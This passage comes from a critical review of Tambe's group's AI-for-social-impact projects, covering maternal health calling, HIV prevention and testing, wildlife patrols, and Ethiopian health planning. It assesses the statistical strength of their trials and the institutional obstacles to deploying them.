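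Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, ran another trial with 34,453 women who enrolled in three monthly cohorts from October to December 2023. They split each cohort in half, balancing the halves for stage of pregnancy and past listening. Between February and April 2024, staff called the women whom the decision-focused bandit picked from one half. The researchers also ran the bandit on the other half to find out whom it would have picked. From June to October, interviewers surveyed 701 women who had been called and 850 from the control group, without knowing who had received a call.

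Listening improved again. Among women selected in the control group it fell by 8.5%, while among those who got calls it rose by 3.6%. The paper's main claim, though, is that the calls improved health behaviour, and it rests on three questions:

| Result | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
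| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

### How strong are the health results?

Dasgupta and colleagues call all three results statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual 5% threshold by a wide margin. The number of questions is a bigger problem. The paper's tables list 22, so about two should have p-values below 0.1 even if the calls had no effect, and three did. The birth-weight result is the strongest, but with 22 independent questions there would be about a one in six chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing one main question in advance or by requiring much lower p-values, and none of the three results would remain significant after the simplest correction of that kind. Fifteen of the 22 differences favoured the women who got calls, which is mildly encouraging.

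In the earlier study, women who got calls did much better on a question about how a baby responds when someone talks to it (p = 0.002), but there was no significant difference on a similar question in the 2024 survey (p = 0.41).

The researchers also misinterpret the birth-weight question. It gave a point only if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kg, the usual cut-off for low birth weight, but they treat it as a sign that mothers had kept track of the weight. An earlier question had asked whether women knew the weight, and 99% of both groups did. If the result is real, about 16% of the women who were called had babies below the cut-off, compared with 23% of the others. That would matter far more than better record-keeping, and would be a remarkable effect for one phone call. Yet the women who were called were no more likely to say they had taken the recommended iron and calcium tablets during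 pregnancy, and no better at naming the pills.

All three figures come only from the first two cohorts. The third cohort, of 12,582 women, showed no significant effect on answers to health questions. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that these women were already listening more, even in the control group, so they had less to learn from extra messages. This is plausible, but calls increased listening in that cohort too. The headline results would be more convincing if they included everyone. Judging by the published standard errors, those results come from about 450 to 500 women in each group.

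The most serious problem is how the researchers chose whom to survey. The bandit selected 4,495 women in each half of the trial. In the treated half, 3,469 answered the service call, and the researchers dropped the 1,026 who didn't. They could not do the same in the control half, because nobody had made service calls to those women. A woman who answers is more likely to have her own phone and a settled address, and so perhaps more money for food and supplements. She might have had a heavier baby even without the call. The control group also lost some of its hardest-to-reach women, because everyone in the survey had to answer the interviewer's call, but the treated women had to answer both that call and the service call.

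Dasgupta and colleagues tried to make the groups comparable by pairing each treated woman with a control woman from the same cohort whose Whittle index, the score that decides who gets a call, was within 0.01 of hers. They matched on this score because it combines all the information the model uses about a woman, so the bandit would have given both women in a pair similar priority. Matching can therefore correct for differences caused by the bandit's selection. But the score predicts how a call will affect listening, so two women with the same score can still differ in their health, their income or their chance of answering the phone. Boehmer and colleagues' proof doesn't solve this problem either, because it covers everyone the algorithm selects, not just those who pick up.

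A safer analysis would survey all the selected women in both halves, whether or not they answered the service call. If calls do nothing for women who miss them, dividing the difference between the halves by 0.77, the share who answered, would estimate the effect on those who did. The earlier study surveyed women this way, but Dasgupta and colleagues changed the method because including women who were never reached dilutes the effect. The division corrects for this dilution without making the groups unequal.

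Even if the health gains are real, the trial can't show how much the algorithm contributed. It had no comparison group in which staff called women at random or in rotation, so calling any other list of women might have produced the same gains. Dasgupta and colleagues deliberately left out such a group because they thought the earlier trials had already established that the bandit chooses well. The evidence from those trials is the 2021 comparison with rotation, which had a p-value of 0.098, and the later comparisons between two versions of the bandit. It's reasonable to think targeting helps, but the evidence that calls increase listening is much stronger.

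### How many women SAHELI reached

According to the programme's history by Verma and colleagues, SAHELI benefited more than 350,000 mothers between April 2022 and the summer of 2025. The group had expected to serve a million by the end of 2023.

The 350,000 figure most likely counts every woman whose listening the system tracked and whom it considered for a call. It can't be the number who got one, because at the 2022 rate of 1,000 calls a week, staff would have made only about 170,000 calls in that time. The women received the recorded messages anyway, so SAHELI changed nothing for most of them, who never got a call. If each call had the same effect as in the decision-focused trial, a week of ARMMAN's calls added about 300 weeks of listening over roughly the next two months.

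## HIV, wildlife and health planning, and the turn to generative AI

Tambe's group has been more successful at testing its systems than at getting them widely used. *Generative AI for Social Impact*, which Tambe wrote with three colleagues, attributes this to a "deployment bottleneck" of three gaps: researchers lack data, the decisions are too complex for standard methods, and the resulting plans don't fit what staff want. The paper illustrates each gap with the group's own projects and proposes a remedy in generative AI, which produces new text, images or data.

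### Choosing peer leaders in Los Angeles

The group's first example of missing data comes from an HIV prevention project among homeless young people in Los Angeles. Social workers train a few of these young people as peer leaders, who encourage their friends to use condoms and get tested. Public health programmes usually choose the most popular people, who often know each other, so several may reach the same circle and miss everyone else.

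An algorithm can spread the leaders out only if it has data on who is friends with whom. Facebook was a poor source, because many of the young people didn't use it or weren't friends there with the people they saw in person. Interviewing everyone could take social workers a week or more. Computer scientists and social workers built a system called CHANGE, which needs interviews with only about a fifth of the group. It picks half of these people at random and then one random friend of each. The random picks cover different parts of the network, and the friends tend to be well connected, since a person with many friends is more likely to be named as somebody's friend.

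Nobody knew how readily advice passes from one friend to another either. CHANGE looks for a set of leaders that does well whatever the answer is:

choose S to maximise the lowest value, over all p, of f(S, p) / OPT(p)

Here, S is the set of leaders, p is the chance that a person passes the advice to a given friend, f is the expected number of people who hear it, and OPT is the most that any set of that size could reach. The system also assumed that only half of those invited would come to the training, and it made a new plan after each session. The researchers had earlier designed a more sophisticated way to map the network, but it required interviewing young people in a strict order, and any one of them could be hard to find.

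*Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 713 young people at three drop-in centres. CHANGE picked the peer leaders in one arm, the researchers picked the most popular people using a full survey of the network in another, and the third arm had no peer leaders. Each centre ran all three arms, six months apart, with a different group of young people each time. The researchers assigned whole groups because friends influence one another, so this was not an ordinary randomised trial. With only three groups in each arm, one unusual group could sway the result.

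About 15% of participants became peer leaders, with half a day of training and three months to talk to their friends. The table shows odds ratios for each behaviour afterwards, relative to the arm without peer leaders, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio below 1 means less risk.

| Behaviour in the past month | CHANGE | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.98) | 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17) |
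| Vaginal sex without a condom | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.04) | 0.88 (0.62 to 1.23) |

Only the first result for CHANGE is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Wilder and colleagues conclude that CHANGE was substantially more effective than picking popular people, but they compared each method only with having no peer leaders, and the intervals for the two methods overlap heavily. The better argument for CHANGE is that its results look at least as good, and it needed far fewer interviews about friendships.

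The trial also relied on self-reported behaviour and did not measure infections. A quarter of participants missed both follow-up surveys, although they had reported similar risks to the other participants at the start. *Generative AI for Social Impact* describes the project as achieving significant reductions among 750 youth "compared to traditional methods", which is a stronger claim than the trial supports.

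### Testing for HIV through contacts

The group now works on HIV testing in South Africa with the World Health Organization and the University of the Witwatersrand. About one in seven people with HIV worldwide are undiagnosed. One way to find them is to ask people who come for a test to refer their sexual partners, but a clinic short of kits and staff has to decide whom to test first.

Choo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing*, treat disease testing as a search through a network. After each test, the clinic can choose among the contacts of everyone tested so far. A positive result raises the chance that a person's partners are positive too, so the best next choice changes as results come in. The method scores each candidate with a Gittins index, an older index related to the Whittle index used in SAHELI.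 If the planner could stop at any point and take a lump sum, a person's index would be the sum that made stopping exactly as good as testing that person and following up their contacts. Someone at moderate risk with many untested partners can therefore rank above someone at higher risk with none.

This rule is provably optimal if the network has no loops. In simulations using records of real sexual networks, it found nearly all the HIV cases after testing half the people, while other methods found about 80%. But the simulations assumed that the whole network was known from the start, and no clinic has that information.

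In *Policy-Embedded Graph Expansion*, Kangaslahti, Choo and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the clinic knows the whole contact network in advance. The clinic learns who a person's contacts are only after testing that person, so the algorithm has to guess at the rest of the network. They show why planning only for the most likely network can fail. Suppose one possible network has a probability of 60% and another 40%. Testing person X is worth 2 in the likelier network and 1 in the other, while testing person Y is worth 1 in the likelier network and 10 in the other. Planning for the likelier network means testing X, even though testing Y is worth more on average (4.6, compared with 1.6 for X).

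The method therefore generates 24 possible networks, calculates everyone's index in each, and tests the person with the highest average. A diffusion model, a kind of AI best known for making pictures, adds imaginary people to these networks. The model learns to turn random noise, step by step, into something that resembles its training data. It takes 72 yes-or-no facts about one person, such as gender and occupation, and generates a corresponding set for a plausible partner. A separate statistical model determines how many partners to add.

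These results also come from simulation, on a public dataset of 778 people, 11% of whom had HIV. After testing a quarter of them, the method found about 15% more cases than the best alternative, a classifier that ranks people by their own characteristics. Without the generated partners, the Gittins rule did only about as well as that classifier, so the method's advantage came from its guesses about hidden contacts. Those guesses were still a poor substitute for the real network. With half the people tested, the method scored 0.74 on a measure that rewards finding cases early, compared with 0.96 for a version that had data on every contact and was also trained on the test data. Kangaslahti and colleagues aim to use the method in South African clinics, but have not yet reported a field trial.

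### Ranger patrols

A park manager who can patrol 5 of 50 regions has 2,118,760 ways to choose them. A computer could check that many, but choosing 10 of 100 regions gives about 17 trillion options, and a randomised plan needs a probability for each. Poachers also respond to patrols, so a plan can stop working. *Generative AI for Social Impact* uses the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) to illustrate this difficulty. According to Perrault and colleagues, PAWS predicts where poachers will strike, uses a security game to decide how to spread patrols, and then plans routes over the terrain.

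The predictions come from rangers' records. A recorded snare proves poaching, but an empty record may only mean that the rangers missed it. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) divide each park into one-kilometre squares and train several models, each without the "no poaching" records from squares with less than a certain amount of patrolling. The planner then gives less weight to squares where the prediction is uncertain. Xu and colleagues say this increases snare detection by 30% on average, but they calculated that figure with their model rather than measuring it in a park.

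They tested the predictions in the field, at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They sent rangers to rarely patrolled areas without telling them which ones the model rated as high, medium or low risk. The table combines two trials in each park. Its last column is calculated from the published distances.

| Park | Predicted risk | Patrolled squares with poaching | Squares with poaching per 100 km patrolled |
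|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | High | 43% | 9 |
| Murchison Falls | Medium | 22% | 10 |
| Murchison Falls | Low | 13% | 5 |
| Srepok | High | 33% | 12 |
| Srepok | Medium | 11% | 4 |
| Srepok | Low | 0% | 0 |

The Cambodian result is strong because rangers covered similar distances in all three kinds of area. In Uganda they walked much further in each high-risk square, which could explain part of the difference. Per kilometre, they did no better there than in medium-risk areas. This comparison understates the model's performance a little, since a second snare in the same square doesn't count, but the Ugandan evidence is still weaker than the percentages suggest.

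*Generative AI for Social Impact* also credits the group's work with a "five-fold increase" in snares detected, citing the same research. In the first month of the Cambodian test, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, and they told the researchers they usually removed 200 or 300. That is between three and five times the usual number, but the test had no control group, and the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016. Some of the snares probably came from outside the test areas, because rangers found poaching in 32 squares of the park that month, and the test areas account for only 19 squares over two months. Xu and colleagues call an earlier one-month test in Uganda inconclusive because it had no control group.

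Finding more snares doesn't show that poaching has fallen. Removing a snare may save an animal, but poachers can replace it or move to another area, and rangers will also find more snares if poaching gets worse. To show a reduction, researchers would need to estimate animal numbers or the snares left behind, in places with and without PAWS, but the field tests measured neither.

*Generative AI for Social Impact* also proposes using diffusion models to plan patrols. A model would generate a priority score for each of the 50 regions, and ordinary software would pick the best five that rangers could reach. Running the model again would give a different set, which would keep patrols unpredictable without a list of every option. The group also wants to train patrol plans against many plausible versions of poachers' behaviour, and to start work in a new park from a model of a similar one. These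 uses may matter more than generating patrols, because Xu and colleagues' planner could already find routes without listing them all. The paper gives no field results for any of these proposals.

### Health posts in Ethiopia

The paper calls its third gap "human–AI alignment". In AI safety, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, even when it is highly capable and acts on its own. The paper uses the term more narrowly, to mean how well the goal programmed into an optimiser matches what the staff want from it.

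Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading rural health posts so that they can offer services such as childbirth and postnatal care. An algorithm can choose the upgrades that would bring the most people within reach of care, but officials may have other aims, such as giving priority to districts where many women give birth at home, and they may not know next year's budget. The group's LEG tool uses a language model to bring a plan closer to officials' advice while guaranteeing a minimum level of coverage. Its HARP tool keeps districts' shares fair as money arrives over several years. The paper mentions deployments in the Afar and Somali regions but doesn't include figures on how many more people can now reach care.

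### Turning a request into a formula

The group's most detailed account of how a language model might close this gap is *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The aim was to let staff at ARMMAN, the nonprofit that used SAHELI, change which mothers get priority by asking in plain English.

The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the request, a list of the facts recorded about each woman, and instructions for writing code. It proposes two reward functions, formulas that set how much an engaged week is worth for each woman. The system then trains a calling policy on each formula in a simulation and calculates how the engaged weeks are divided among women of different ages, incomes and education levels. The language model uses these results to choose the formula that seems to fit the request best, which then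 serves as an example when it writes the next pair. After two rounds it gives its final choice. The researchers have their own formula for the request, but they use it only to score the result and do not give it to the model.

One request was to favour older mothers. In the formulas below, s is 1 if a woman is engaged and 0 otherwise, and "oldest" is 1 if she is in the oldest age group:

Researchers' formula: 0.1s + 2s × oldest

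Model's first attempt: 0.6s + 0.4s × oldest

Model's revised version: s + 0.2s × oldest

All three formulas favour older women, but by very different amounts. The researchers' formula makes an engaged week count 21 times as much for a woman in the oldest group as for anyone else. The model's first attempt makes it count 67% more, and its revised version 20% more. Behari and colleagues present this as an example of the model refining its weights, yet the revision moved further from their formula. The request didn't specify how strongly to favour older women, so the model had to pick a weight without guidance, although that decision belongs to ARMMAN.

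The model can also misidentify who should benefit. Another request concerned women who have difficulty with technology, by which the researchers meant women who rely on a husband's or family member's phone. The model first chose women who were illiterate, used their husband's phone or took calls in the evening. After revision, it chose only women who used their husband's phone and also had a link to a health centre, ARMMAN or another nonprofit. This left out women who share a family phone and many whose husbands own the phone. The simulation could not correct the mistake because it showed the model only who benefited, with no information about whom the researchers meant.

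Across 16 requests, the system scored an average of 0.93 on a scale where 0 means calling women at random and 1 means using the researchers' formula. Without the revision step it scored 0.87, and the usual formula, which treats all women equally, scored 0.57. These tests were simulations with requests in English, and ARMMAN did not use the system. Behari and colleagues want health experts to check which groups gain before anyone acts on a plan. *Generative AI for Social Impact* suggests showing staff several plans based on different readings of the request, which would help with both mistakes.

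### Why projects stall

Tambe and his co-authors describe the bottleneck mainly as a set of technical problems, but the researchers whom Majumdar and colleagues interviewed talked mostly about institutions. The interview study covers 38 projects, including five by its own authors.

The pressure on academics to publish can also cut a deployment short. One interviewee said a deployment may last just long enough to write a paper, and another said projects had ended when the student running them graduated. Staff at partner organisations took on the research on top of their normal jobs, and many were volunteers who soon left. One researcher waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails. Another spent months on a project before the partner realised it had never collected the necessary data.

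Money was a problem even after a system worked. An HIV prevention researcher said the research team had delivered the programme itself, and that the partner would have liked it to continue but could not have run it. Another team gave wildlife organisations grants to hire people to maintain its software, but the organisations still couldn't keep it going.

Partners sometimes disagreed about whether they wanted AI at all. A senior wildlife official was enthusiastic, but the rangers told researchers that they needed better shoes and guns, because the poachers were better armed. This is also a gap between an optimiser's goal and what staff want, but translating the rangers' words into a formula more accurately wouldn't close it.

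The study is limited because 21 of its 26 interviewees worked in the United States and all 26 described partners' problems from the outside. Still, people close to Tambe's programme share the concern. Yadav, who worked on the Los Angeles trial and co-wrote the study, spoke at the *Workshop on AI for HIV prevention* on the same morning as Tambe. In his talk, Tambe discussed generative AI as a way to extend the work. Yadav asked whether projects last because of their technical design or because they fit into an organisation's existing routines.

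### Which obstacles generative AI could ease

The best argument for generative AI is that it could save labour. In *Towards Foundation-model-based Multiagent System to Accelerate AI for Social Impact*, Zhao, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) propose language-model agents that would discuss a problem with a nonprofit, express it in mathematics, adapt an existing algorithm and test it in simulation, with people involved at every stage. The proposal has no results, but language models can already do much of the engineering that such projects need, including building apps. One of Majumdar and colleagues' interviewees said machine-learning researchers may not know how to build them. Some interviewees wanted general-purpose models as reusable building blocks, while others thought a partner would trust only a system made for its own problem.

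Systems like the Decision-Language Model could also help when priorities change. One interviewee said conditions in the field keep changing while the software stays the same. If staff could adjust a system themselves, they would depend less on researchers who have moved on to other work. They would still need time to check the results, and many partners lack that time.

Generative AI is less able to help with missing data. A diffusion model can suggest what an untested person's partners might be like, but its output is based on other people's networks, so it may be wrong for a new population. It can't recover records that a partner organisation never kept or provide those that the organisation hasn't shared.

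Generative AI also doesn't provide the money or staff needed to deliver the help that an algorithm distributes. In Los Angeles, CHANGE selected the peer leaders, but the programme also needed trainers, weekly meetings, and payments of $60 for the training and $20 for each meeting. It relied on social workers who had served the centres for ten years. Generative AI doesn't change what universities reward either. If it makes pilots cheaper to start, more of them may compete for the same few staff.

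Language models can help with maintenance by repairing and updating code, but someone still has to notice when a system fails and take responsibility for it. One option is to build on software that another organisation already maintains. Xu and colleagues planned to add PAWS to SMART, a record-keeping tool used in more than 800 protected areas. Another option is to find a company to support the system, which one of Majumdar and colleagues' interviewees considered necessary for large deployments. But another interviewee's industry partner lost interest in their joint project after the launch of ChatGPT because it wanted to work on generative AI instead.
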